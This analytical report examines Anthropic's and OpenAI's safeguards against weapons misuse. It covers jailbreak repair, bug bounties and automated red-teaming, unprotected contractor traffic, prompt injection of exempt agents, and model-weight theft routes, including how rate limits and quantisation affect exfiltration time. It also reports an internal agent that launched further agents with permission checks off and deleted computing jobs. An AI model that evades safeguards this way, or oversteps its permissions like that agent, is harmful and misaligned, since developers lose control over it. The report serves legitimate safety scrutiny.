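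Anthropic had promised to discuss repair times again in its next risk report, which it published in August 2026. Two detailed accounts of that report, one by Mowshowitz and one in The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), give no times for repairing jailbreaks. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its February estimate of the risk from very low to low because it discovered that its classifiers were not covering contractors' conversations.

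### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI's most informative account of repairing jailbreaks covers its work with UK AISI from May to August 2025. The testers found universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitors, some by hand and others with automated attacks. OpenAI then used these jailbreaks as a test set to measure whether the monitors were improving. This method has the same weakness as Anthropic's test on stored data, because a monitor can improve against a fixed set of attacks without improving much against new ones. The weekly contact between the two teams partly offset this weakness, since UK AISI could attack each new version.

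OpenAI reported that the rest of its testing of the biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns. It did not report how long it took to repair any biological jailbreak, even though its framework lists patching time as a possible measure of safeguards. OpenAI fixed the security flaws that CAISI found in one day, but that is little evidence of how fast it could retrain a monitor.

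OpenAI relied heavily on account bans to protect against jailbreaks it had not yet repaired. The risk of a ban is a serious obstacle for someone developing a jailbreak, who will probably set off many alarms. It does much less to stop a novice who copies a finished jailbreak, because one that gets past all the monitors may not set off any alarms. If such a jailbreak became public, OpenAI would have to depend on repairing it quickly.

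### Later classifiers and stronger attacks

In research Anthropic published in January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It reads each reply together with the message that prompted it, because a reply can look harmless without that context. Human red-teamers found 2.2 times fewer serious weaknesses per attempt than they had with separate classifiers. They had found about one serious weakness per 53,000 queries in the last-generation system. If the comparison used the same counts, the rate for the exchange classifier would be about one per 118,000.

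An exchange classifier uses more compute, so Anthropic runs a less demanding check first. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe that reads Claude's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. The probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to the more powerful classifier. Anthropic had listed this kind of defence in May 2025 as a possible response if jailbreaks became too common. The whole system uses about 1% more compute, compared with 23.7% more for the improved classifiers a year earlier, and it refuses fewer harmless requests.

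When Anthropic announced the new system, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it. A brief history of jailbreaks by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes this as a first for Anthropic's defences and dates it to January (CNAS, 2026). But a month later, Anthropic was still repairing the most recent jailbreak of the classifiers in its products, which may not have been the same as the system in the research.

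UK AISI's measurements also show progress. The institute's experts took minutes to find a universal jailbreak in earlier models and several hours in later generations, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Every system they tested remained vulnerable. The need for several hours of expert work will deter a novice working alone, but it would not stop a skilled person who wanted to publish a jailbreak for others.

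These hours can't be compared directly with the 50 hours that winners of Anthropic's public challenge needed, or with the 27 hours that attackers reported against the last-generation classifiers. The attackers had different skills and access, and the tests used different definitions of success. In 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, noting that companies and governments still had no agreed way to describe that severity. It also invited researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of its model Claude Fable 5.

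Mowshowitz concluded from the August risk report that UK AISI was much better at finding new jailbreaks than the rest of Anthropic's efforts, and doubted that even UK AISI was close to the limit of what was possible. If so, the bounty participants were missing attacks that other people could find. The following month, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to people who had spoken to the Financial Times. Anthropic therefore released the model untested by what may have been its best source of jailbreaks.

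But the company's own search for jailbreaks was improving quickly. On 19 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bug bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison used the same eight questions on three generations of production classifiers, for a total of 24 question-classifier pairs. The automated system beat the best human submission on 23 pairs and matched it on the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

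The result shows that the bounties had left stronger attacks undiscovered. That weakens Anthropic's May 2025 argument, which relied on bounty participants and others finding a jailbreak before an attacker could make much use of it. However, Anthropic compared the attacks one question at a time and did not say how much dangerous detail the best ones obtained, so the result doesn't show that the system found a universal jailbreak, or whether the newest classifiers were harder to break than the older ones.

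With the automated system, Anthropic can attack a new classifier for two days before deploying it, and again after every repair, without waiting for volunteers. But attackers could build similar tools as capable models become easier to obtain, and UK and US government testers had already used automation to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic had repaired jailbreaks more slowly than it hoped even when people had to find them.

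## Traffic and users the safeguards did not cover

Someone who reaches a model by a route where no classifier runs doesn't need a jailbreak. Engineers therefore have to connect the classifier to every route, including the developer's internal tools and public products. In October 2024, Anthropic listed consistency across platforms as unfinished work, but its classifiers failed to cover an entire set of platforms for eleven months after it released Claude Opus 4.

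### The contractors' conversations

Anthropic pays people to talk to its models and judge their answers, and uses the results to improve the models. Many of these people work for outside vendors, on what the company calls human feedback platforms. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had protected none of the traffic on these platforms from May 2025, when it first deployed the classifiers, until April 2026. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

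That is an average of 2,660 exchanges per person, far more than the dozens of queries Anthropic expected a novice to need.

The cause was a software setting, meant for Anthropic's internal use, that turned off blocking and was also applied to the contractors' traffic. A company needs some setting like this because people who test a model for dangerous abilities have to see its unfiltered answers. But this one also turned off the logging of anything the classifiers would have caught. Staff watching for alarms would have seen none from these platforms, whether or not any of the 50,000 people using them had asked anything dangerous. Comparing the number of requests the models answered with the number the classifiers checked could have exposed the problem.

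Anthropic had relied on vendors to vet contractors. Many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for. The company acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, argues that a gap this long in a critical control was a serious incident regardless of its consequences.

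The gap ended in April 2026. That month, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model, and were using models outside their assigned work. This route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biological classifiers. Given the timing, the tip may also have led Anthropic to the larger gap, though The Next Web treats the two as separate incidents.

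Anthropic contained the second failure within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It checked the logs and judged the risk low. Mowshowitz agrees that the contractors were unlikely to be working on weapons, but is more worried that they were collecting answers to train another model. Anthropic could evidently act quickly once someone told it about a problem, but it had taken eleven months to end a much larger one on the same platforms.

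### The search for misuse

Anthropic still had transcripts of the contractors' conversations, so it could look for misuse afterwards. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who use the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of these. Another 378 came from red-teaming, and the remaining 62 came from neither source.

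Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations covered material that could serve both harmful and legitimate purposes.

This is fairly good evidence about ordinary contractors but much weaker evidence about red-teamers. Red-teamers are supposed to ask dangerous questions, so staff might not have recognised an attacker even in a transcript they read. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 that Sonnet 5 had flagged, staff also read only about 8% of those. If an attacker had produced five of the 378, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two times in three.

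Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Short conversations provide limited reassurance, because a person can start a new one every day for months. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic makes a similar argument for keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models: someone developing a biological weapon may send requests that look harmless individually and form a pattern only when put together. Reviewers would have to group the contractors' conversations by person to find such a pattern.

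There are better reasons to think little harm resulted. Very few people want to build such weapons, and an attacker would first have had to learn that contractors were using unfiltered models.

### The corrected risk estimate

Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, nine months into the gap. The report rated the risk that its models would help people produce known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low. In August, Anthropic changed the February rating to low, explaining that it had not considered "our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It also raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that a model itself acts harmfully, mainly because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

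Anthropic was more concerned that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz thinks this is the right worry. If someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, he would consider it quite possible that they had found a way around them without a jailbreak.

Other incidents support this concern. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and the company noticed only during a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. For a few days after Claude Fable 5 launched, a bug on one product surface weakened a defence against copying the model. An employee's agent that was neither logged nor automatically monitored followed outdated instructions and started further agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic found out when one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. None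 of these incidents involved the biological classifiers, but each shows how a company can have a control and fail to apply it everywhere.

Anthropic's Deployment Standard already addressed this kind of failure. It set criteria for partners' environments and for trusted users, who may have weaker safeguards only if other controls compensate. Anthropic could be sure it met these criteria only if it had a complete list of the places where its models ran.

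The 50,000 contractors had the exemption meant for trusted users, but Anthropic had not vetted them the way it vetted customers. Given what the company later admitted about the vendors' screening, it seems unlikely to have met the trusted-user requirement for these contractors on release day.

Anthropic has since announced some broader fixes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which describes wider monitoring of agents used inside the company and controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Anthropic also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027. These records would make it easier to find other unprotected traffic, provided they cover its contractors' platforms.

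### Exemptions for vetted users

Anthropic turns off the classifiers for some customers whose work requires it. A vaccine developer, for example, may need answers that would be dangerous to give to other users. Staff vet these customers manually, checking that the organisation is legitimate, complies with Anthropic's policies, and has good information security.

The security check matters because anyone who steals an exempt customer's key also gets the exemption. In May 2025, Anthropic judged it unlikely that an attacker would get sustained help by exploiting these exemptions. It has since seen attackers use compromised accounts and keys against the customers who owned them, and it caught several of these attacks only by examining many requests together. Those attackers were not seeking help with weapons, but their attacks show that stolen access is a practical problem. Anthropic cannot examine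 requests together in the same way for customers whose contracts prevent it from keeping their data.

An attacker might also take over an exempt customer's AI agent through prompt injection, without stealing a key. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and an agent that reads them may follow them as if they came from its user. Anthropic judged it extremely unlikely that an attacker could use this method to get meaningful help with a biological weapon from an agent that was exempt from the classifiers and had broad internet access.

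One of its arguments is that if people could reliably hijack agents, they would already be doing so to get free computing for ordinary work, yet no large operation of this kind appears to have succeeded. This is reasonable evidence against large-scale hijacking, but weaker evidence against hijacking by a single attacker, who might need only a few dozen answers and could concentrate on one poorly protected agent.

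Anthropic later used a similar arrangement for a whole model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5, which is public, has broader classifier coverage. Mythos 5 is available only by invitation, mainly because of its hacking ability. The invitation process therefore has to prevent some of the misuse that classifiers block on Fable 5.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, its trusted access programme was not ready, so it had no exempt customers to manage. A company that gives vetted researchers a less restricted model depends on each researcher's institution to keep other people from using it.

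### Weapons outside the classifiers' scope

Even where Anthropic's launch classifiers ran, they covered only biological weapons, while its capability threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

Anthropic justified this by interpreting the Deployment Standard to mean that it must identify the most salient and likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. It acknowledged that one could read the standard as requiring more comprehensive coverage. It also wrote that its protection was weaker against approaches to these weapons that it had not focused on, and that its interpretation did not require strong assurance against those approaches.

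There are good reasons to start with biology. A pathogen that spreads from person to person could kill far more people than a chemical attack, and Mowshowitz agrees that such pathogens should be the focus. Covering more subjects would also mean refusing more harmless questions. Still, anyone reading the standard in February 2025 would reasonably have expected it to cover chemical weapons, since the threshold names them.

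Anthropic had already built classifiers for chemical weapons and let the public try to bypass them, so it had the technology to cover chemistry at launch but chose not to.

In October 2026, Anthropic was still calling the classifiers it tested in its bug bounties "biological weapons classifiers". Its roadmap describes ASL-3 protections more broadly, as safeguards for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Those protections also include refusal training and access controls, so both descriptions can be true even if no classifier blocks chemical questions.

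### Who can check full coverage

OpenAI stated that its two monitors ran on 100% of ChatGPT agent's traffic. This is a stronger claim than Anthropic could make about its classifiers, because some Anthropic customers were exempt. But OpenAI's claim covers only that one product. In 2025, Anthropic could have made the same claim about its chat application, and the claim could have been true even while contractors used the same models without protection.

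Outsiders can partly test a developer's claim about which traffic its safeguards cover by sending dangerous requests through the product and seeing whether the monitors respond. UK AISI's testers found gaps in OpenAI's product configuration this way. Outsiders cannot test a platform open only to staff or contractors, and may not know it exists, so the public has to rely on the company for information about its safeguards.

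Anthropic's risk reports give outsiders more information than before, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting. The evaluation organisation METR reviewed part of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes this review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

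Their review did not cover biological weapons. Even if it had, it would probably have missed the contractor gap in February, because Anthropic had not considered those platforms when it wrote that month's report. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has had the power to request an outside review of the reports, but it did not request one for the August report.

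Reviewers with access to the systems can find more. A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since patched. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators and giving them deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. If that access included traffic records, they could check whether the classifiers cover every route, including the contractors' platforms.

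Anthropic said it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. The Next Web noted in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. OpenAI may have no such gaps or may not have found them, and its claim about ChatGPT agent's traffic is consistent with both.

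## Protection of model weights and the change to Anthropic's standard before release

Classifiers, monitors and account bans work only on computers that the developer or its partners control. When Anthropic found that its classifiers were not protecting contractors' conversations, it could still turn them on and search the old transcripts for misuse. Anthropic could not have done either if someone had copied the model's weights and run them elsewhere.

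### What a thief would get

Anthropic expected attackers to need long, repeated conversations with the model. Someone who stole a copy could have as many of these conversations as they wanted, and Anthropic would see none of them. The hardware needed to run the model is expensive, but people can rent it.

A stolen copy of the model would still have its refusal training, but a thief would probably soon remove it by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it answers dangerous questions. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to its Deployment Standard that this would probably be easy, and that a model might be unable to pass red-teaming if its weights were public.

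Theft of model weights is also permanent, because nobody can recall the stolen file and the thief can sell it or post it online. By contrast, when a developer blocks a jailbreak, everyone who was using it has to find another.

### How an attacker could reach the weights

Anthropic intended ASL-3 security to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who attack organizations indiscriminately, but not states that specifically target the company.

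Anthropic identified six routes that these attackers might use. Four are ways to get in, through employees' laptops and phones, suppliers' software, the offices, and cloud servers. The fifth is to expand limited access until it includes the weights, and the sixth is to get the data out. Most outsiders would have to succeed at several of these, so a company can still prevent the theft after an intruder gets in. An employee who already has access to the weights only needs to get the data out, which makes insiders especially hard to defend against.

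### From the October 2024 plan to the May 2025 report

Anthropic had added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3 by the time it released Claude Opus 4. It described four of them in some detail. Its non-binding plan from October 2024, seven months before the release, shows which of the four it already intended to build.

| Control | Plan, October 2024 | Report, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Second person's approval for access to weights | Planned | In place |
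| Approved-software lists on staff devices | Planned for every device | In place, share of devices not given |
| Signed code changes | Code review planned, signatures not mentioned | Signatures mandatory for the most sensitive code |
| Limits on outgoing data | Not mentioned | In place, but "preliminary" |

The approval procedure was probably the most mature of the four. An employee who needs the weights has to confirm their identity with a physical key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires. Anthropic had discussed the idea publicly in July 2023 and described nearly the same procedure in its 2024 plan. The procedure makes a stolen account much less useful to a hacker, who still needs a second person's approval. It protects less against two employees working together, or a colleague who approves requests without reading them.

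A computer with an approved-software list runs only the programs on that list, so an employee who opens a malicious attachment is less likely to let an attacker in. Anthropic claimed only that this control, together with its intrusion-detection software, blocks less sophisticated malware. A skilled attacker can often misuse an approved program, such as a web browser.

Signed code changes protect against tampering with the software around the weights. Each change has a cryptographic signature that shows which developer made it, and an attacker cannot forge one without that developer's key. The 2024 plan included mandatory review of production code and checks on where software packages came from. By May 2025, Anthropic also required signatures in the code repositories that contain weights and security systems, and had assigned teams to own the critical parts. Claude helped review routine changes,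 especially to less sensitive files.

The limits on outgoing data were the main new idea. Anthropic described them as more experimental than its other controls, many of which followed established practice at other companies.

The comparison shows what Anthropic had in place by the release, but not how much of it the company built after its February warning. In October, Anthropic had written that many of the planned measures were already in place, but it did not identify them. Its May report also did not mention a planned set of research tools that would let staff work without direct access to the weights. Such tools would reduce the number of employees who could steal a model.

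### How the size of the weights slows a thief

A large model's weights take up far more space than the text it writes. A company can therefore make copying the weights very slow, without affecting ordinary use, by limiting how fast data can leave the systems where they are stored. The time a thief needs is the size of the file divided by that rate.

Anthropic's May report gives neither the size of Claude Opus 4 nor the level of the limits. In February 2026, Anthropic described its weights as "multi-terabyte". The file size of 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits) and the four rates used below are assumptions.

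| Assumed rate for outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second (a fast connection with no limit) | 27 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 6 months |

Without a limit on the rate of outgoing data, a thief could finish copying the weights before the security team had looked into its first alert. At 10 megabits per second, copying 2 terabytes would take more than two weeks, which would give the team time to notice. Answers to customers use much less data. A 500-word answer takes up about 3 kilobytes, so 2 terabytes equals more than 600 million answers. The limits would have to apply to small groups of machines, because a popular service sends so many answers in total that a theft could go unnoticed among them.

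A thief can also shrink the file first. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 makes the file a quarter of the size, usually with little loss of ability. That would cut the 18.5 days to less than five. The limits also don't stop someone from carrying a disk out of a data centre. Anthropic has to send weights to its cloud partners, so it presumably needs a way to lift the limits for approved transfers, which an attacker could try to exploit.

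Setting the limits had also helped Anthropic detect and respond to intrusions, because its staff had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. The company saw the limits as a step towards keeping the weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, in case this became necessary.

### What was unfinished on release day

Anthropic was fairly open about the gaps. It expected the limits on outgoing data to make undetected theft of the weights very difficult "over time", once it had lowered them far enough, which implies that they were not yet that low on release day. The Security Standard did not require such limits, so this does not show that Anthropic fell short of it.

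Anthropic was also still working on "exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Most companies need some exceptions, because a rule that suits most employees can prevent a few from doing their jobs. But Anthropic did not say how many exceptions it had or which controls they affected. An exception for internal use also left the contractors' conversations unprotected.

Outside auditors had reviewed the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. Anthropic also held several security certifications, some of which required audits, but these cover a company's general security, not weight theft specifically. It ran simulated attacks to find weaknesses but did not publish the results. It did not report an outside audit of how well the finished ASL-3 controls worked. The Security Standard required only that Anthropic plan such audits, so the company could meet that criterion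 before anyone had done one.

Anthropic had 5.2% of its employees working on security, including people in "security-adjacent" roles. Anthropic counted this as fulfilling its commitment, and the figure did fall just within the expected range of 5 to 10%.

### The change of 14 May

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic reduced the number of employees its Security Standard required it to guard against. The change came 79 days after its warning and eight days before the release.

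In version 2.1 of the policy, which took effect in March, Anthropic committed to controls against "most insider risk". It excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign government. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excludes all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because it refers to access to systems that process the weights, not to skill. It covers a junior engineer with that access but not an expert hacker in the sales department. The March wording required Anthropic to consider an engineer who decided to steal the weights for money, but the May wording did not if the engineer had access to those systems.

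The change is easy to miss because it is in a footnote. The main text of both versions lists internal employees among the attackers Anthropic will protect against. Anthropic called the revision minor on its page of policy versions, where it also posted a marked-up comparison with the previous text.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the change log. On weapons, it was concerned that large numbers of people might use an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to make this possible. It also thought the number of employees who could steal a model was too small to affect the risk significantly. ASL-3 security also applies at a second threshold, for models that can do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. At that threshold, the company was mainly worried that models would sabotage its work from the inside, which does not require theft.

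The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable as a comparison of likelihoods, but access through a leak would last much longer. Skilled people had broken Anthropic's classifiers in about 50 hours of work, and stealing the weights was probably harder. Anthropic's forecast allowed for public jailbreaks on 10 to 20% of days, or about 37 to 73 days a year, while a leaked model would be available every day. A 10 to 20% chance of a leak at the start of a year would therefore produce as many expected days of access that year as the forecast allowed for jailbreaks.

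The chance that an employee would steal the weights and publish them was probably well below 10%, which supports Anthropic's position. But a leaked model would remain available for years, and its users would avoid the worse answers that jailbreaks often produce. Anthropic also found no public universal jailbreaks in the first nine months, and the better the classifiers work, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from theft.

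### Had Anthropic met the earlier standard?

The critic who compared Claude Opus 4 with o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro suspected that Anthropic had changed the rule because it could not comply. A company whose controls already met the March wording would have had no obvious reason to weaken it a week before a launch. The policy required ASL-3 security, or equally good temporary measures, as soon as Anthropic could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, so the critic thought Anthropic might have been breaking its own policy between its decision about Claude Opus 4 and 14 May.

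The critic allowed for three innocent explanations:

- Anthropic had temporary measures that met the March wording but were too costly to keep. It could, for instance, have deleted every copy of the weights outside secure storage until the rule changed.
- A late security assessment found a weakness, and Anthropic used temporary measures until it had changed the policy.
- Anthropic made its decision about the model after 14 May, so the March wording never applied to it.

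The critic hoped the third was wrong, because if it were right, Anthropic would have made the decision at most eight days before the release. Delaying the tests until the rule had changed would have been especially bad.

Anthropic's account makes a late decision more plausible than the critic assumed. The company had already chosen to protect its next model in any case, so it could prepare for months without making a formal decision. On release day, it was still testing whether the protections were necessary. Its launch report gives no date for the decision.

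Under the March wording, Anthropic could also have argued that it had dealt with "most insider risk" if most of its employees could not access the weights, but it would then have had little need to change the text.

Some of the critic's other objections apply whether or not Anthropic broke its policy. Anthropic did not define "systems that process model weights" or say how many employees had access to them. If those employees include everyone who works with the weights other than through a restricted interface, they could be a large share of the technical staff. Criminals often break into companies by taking over an employee's account, so a company that is not secure against its own engineers may struggle to be secure against organised crime, which the standard still required.

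Anthropic's approval procedure partly protects against account takeover, because someone who takes over one account still needs a second person's approval. The procedure also hinders a dishonest engineer. If it worked well enough to stop criminals who had taken over an engineer's account, Anthropic would have had less reason to exclude engineers from the threats the standard covers.

The critic also pointed out that employees can judge their company's security by asking themselves how they would steal the weights. Once the standard excludes theft by employees, finding a worryingly easy way to do it no longer shows that the company has fallen short of the standard, and employees have less reason to complain.

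The critic did not think weaker security for Claude Opus 4 was a disaster, and had some sympathy for the view that weight security matters less for weapons risks at this level of capability. The critic worried more about later models, because ASL-3 security has to last until a model reaches the next threshold. By then, the weights could be much more valuable to thieves, and people could do much more with them.

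### Two readings of one goal

Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) comes closest to an inside account. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, and he led the rewrite that took effect in February 2026. Writing for himself, not the company, he reports "confusion" about what ASL-3 security was supposed to achieve.

Some people thought even a technically skilled employee with authorised access to the weights should be unable to steal them. Karnofsky considers this goal unrealistic, given how little time Anthropic turned out to have. Others thought the standard didn't cover such employees, and he believes the company probably meets this weaker requirement.

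The March wording is much closer to the first reading, because it excluded employees with access only if they were highly sophisticated and a state had compromised them. If Karnofsky is right about the time available, Anthropic probably had not met a strict reading of that wording, and the critic's suspicion was sound. But Karnofsky does not say which reading the company's leaders accepted in early 2025, or when they decided about Claude Opus 4, so his account doesn't establish that Anthropic broke its policy. It shows that people disagreed about which thieves the company had to stop. Anthropic did not settle the wording until eight days before the release, seven months after it published its plan for stopping thieves.

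Karnofsky credits the policy with leading Anthropic to expand its security staff more aggressively and put more work into protecting its weights. Much of that work went into a few measures, especially limits on outgoing data. He considers these limits a fairly good bet, but thinks Anthropic would probably meet the lower standard without them.

Karnofsky worries that this focus led the company to underinvest in what he calls the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that make most kinds of attack harder. The limits would do little to stop an intruder who wants customer data or wants to tamper with a model's training, because neither requires copying terabytes of weights. Karnofsky takes some of the blame because he had emphasised weight security himself. He was also defending a new policy with fewer fixed requirements, so an example of a requirement that misdirected effort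 suited his argument. But the company's later plans suggest that others at Anthropic agreed with him.

### Cloud companies and the meaning of "insider"

The May change turned out to exclude more people than Anthropic had explained at the time. Anthropic sells access to Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep copies of the weights in many of their data centres. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that this arrangement was incompatible with the policy.

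Habryka's argument starts from Anthropic's promise to protect the weights from corporate spies. A senior executive at one of the cloud companies could order a team to take the weights. The team would have physical access to the machines and could alter the access logs. Preventing people who control a machine from reading its memory is extremely difficult, and most data centres lack the protections that Anthropic has recommended for this. Habryka thought it about 50% likely that at least one of the three cloud companies had a team capable of such a theft, but only about 6% likely that any of them would try it on a competitor within a year. He objected that Anthropic's choice did not match what its policy promised, though he did not consider the choice especially reckless.

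Two Anthropic employees replied to the post. Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, wrote that Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deploys its models, with no exceptions for cloud companies. Habryka reports that Clinton then referred him to the change of 14 May. Karnofsky replied that the May change had put this threat outside the policy. He took "insider" to include people at partner companies with authorised access, and cited a US government definition that he thought supported this reading.

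Habryka's argument was stronger. The policy's footnote about insiders is attached to the words "internal employees", and in the change log Anthropic justified the exclusion by citing the small number of employees who might steal a model. Few readers would conclude from either that an executive at Amazon is an insider at Anthropic. Habryka estimated that the broad reading excludes 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights, but the footnote refers to access to the systems that process the weights, and many data-centre staff have that access.

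Karnofsky's defence of the exclusion is more persuasive than his reading of the text. He was mainly worried about lone terrorists and small groups, and a large technology company that stole Claude would be unlikely to give it to them. For models of this ability, he thought it was enough to keep out most "opportunistic attackers". Anthropic describes its lower standard, ASL-2, in almost the same words. If he is right, the weights of Claude Opus 4 may not have needed ASL-3 security.

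He promised to push for clearer wording in the next version. In its risk report three months later, Anthropic repeated the definition of a sophisticated insider and still listed corporate spies among the attackers it protects against. Anthropic did not explain in the report's appendix on weight security whether employees of cloud companies are insiders.

### Anthropic's weight security in 2026

The February 2026 risk report lists ten notable security controls. Anthropic no longer called its limits on outgoing data preliminary, but it claimed only that they make a large theft slower and easier to detect. Several other controls deal with stolen passwords and keys. Staff with privileged access to cloud systems must log in again every hour, only approved company devices can connect to systems that contain weights, and those systems reject sensitive requests from unapproved network locations even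 if the login details are correct. Anthropic may have had some of these controls in 2025 without listing them.

Anthropic continued to exclude sophisticated insiders, but gave a different reason. In May 2025 it had argued that the threats did not justify protecting against such insiders. In February 2026 it wrote that stopping them, or the most capable state hackers, would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both reasons can be true, but the second is closer to Karnofsky's account. It would also have been more useful to readers of the policy in May 2025, when Anthropic said only that it had removed unnecessary protection from a footnote.

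Anthropic also changed the standard's status. In the February report, it kept the phrase "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" but presented this as an aim of its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, covers the AI Safety Levels in an appendix of notes. The company's safety roadmap now contains specific security goals.

The main security goal there closely matches Karnofsky's criticism. By July 2027, Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements across many areas, on the grounds that security depends on its weakest point and requires a company to get many small things right. All full-time employees can read the complete list, but the public version leaves out some details to avoid helping attackers. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to check whether the company has met the goal.

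In May 2026, Anthropic postponed some more ambitious research to concentrate on these improvements. One postponed project was to find out whether its researchers could work on isolated networks, which the limits on outgoing data were supposed to prepare for. Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September. It had also become sceptical that isolated networks would be practical within one to two years, by which time it thought powerful AI might exist.

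On 19 October, Anthropic announced that it had broadly achieved the substance of this phase. It had built a prototype of its main systems under extreme security and done work on it to measure how much the restrictions would reduce productivity. It had not focused on the physical security that a real version would need. The company planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments "in the near future", a more optimistic position than the one it held in May.

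Anthropic also built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers came from a particular set of weights. As part of this work, it began adding cryptographic signatures to all the text its models produce internally, which has exposed one rare, harmless fault. The signatures could help staff notice if someone altered or replaced a model, but they would not stop anyone from copying it.

Anthropic also added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of the computing platforms in them, because it is building more of its own data centres. This should make it less dependent on cloud companies' staff, but it will have to guard more sites itself.

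These measures would not keep out a determined state. Karnofsky sees no plausible way for Anthropic to protect its weights from state-backed programmes within about two years without pausing development or restricting its models so severely that the effect is similar. He cites RAND, which considers the highest level on its security scale currently impossible to reach and thinks developers would probably need help from national security agencies to get there.

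### What OpenAI disclosed

In the two short paragraphs on security in its system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI listed access control, infrastructure hardening, controls on outgoing data, and monitoring as its defences against theft. It also has internal teams that detect intrusions, study attackers and deal with insider threats. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI mentioned additional controls to protect the "helpful-only" version of the model, which it trains to answer dangerous questions so that it can measure the model's abilities. Someone who stole that version would not need to remove the refusal training.

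OpenAI's framework lists several security controls for High capability, and the card covers only some of them.

| Control in OpenAI's framework | Security section of the ChatGPT agent card |
|---|---|
| Up-to-date threat models | A threat intelligence team |
| Several overlapping barriers | Yes |
| Strictly limited access with multi-factor authentication | Access control, type of authentication not given |
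| Checks on software suppliers | Not mentioned |
| Security staff on call around the clock | A detection and response team, hours not given |
| Regular outside audits | Not mentioned |

Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was claiming to meet its own standard. Its Safety Advisory Group had judged the security controls sufficient, which could mean that OpenAI met every requirement for High capability, or that the group considered the controls good enough for this release despite some shortcomings. The gaps in the card are not evidence of gaps in OpenAI's security, since a company of its size almost certainly uses multi-factor authentication and probably commissions audits.

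OpenAI's card does not show when the controls protecting the model weights were ready. The company's framework requires them during development as well as at release, so they should have been in place before 17 July. OpenAI did not give dates, the share of staff working on security, or a list of unfinished work, so the card also does not show how the company used the 142 days after its warning to protect the weights. OpenAI also did not say which attackers the controls should defeat, whereas Google DeepMind had at least stated which level on RAND's scale its protections met.

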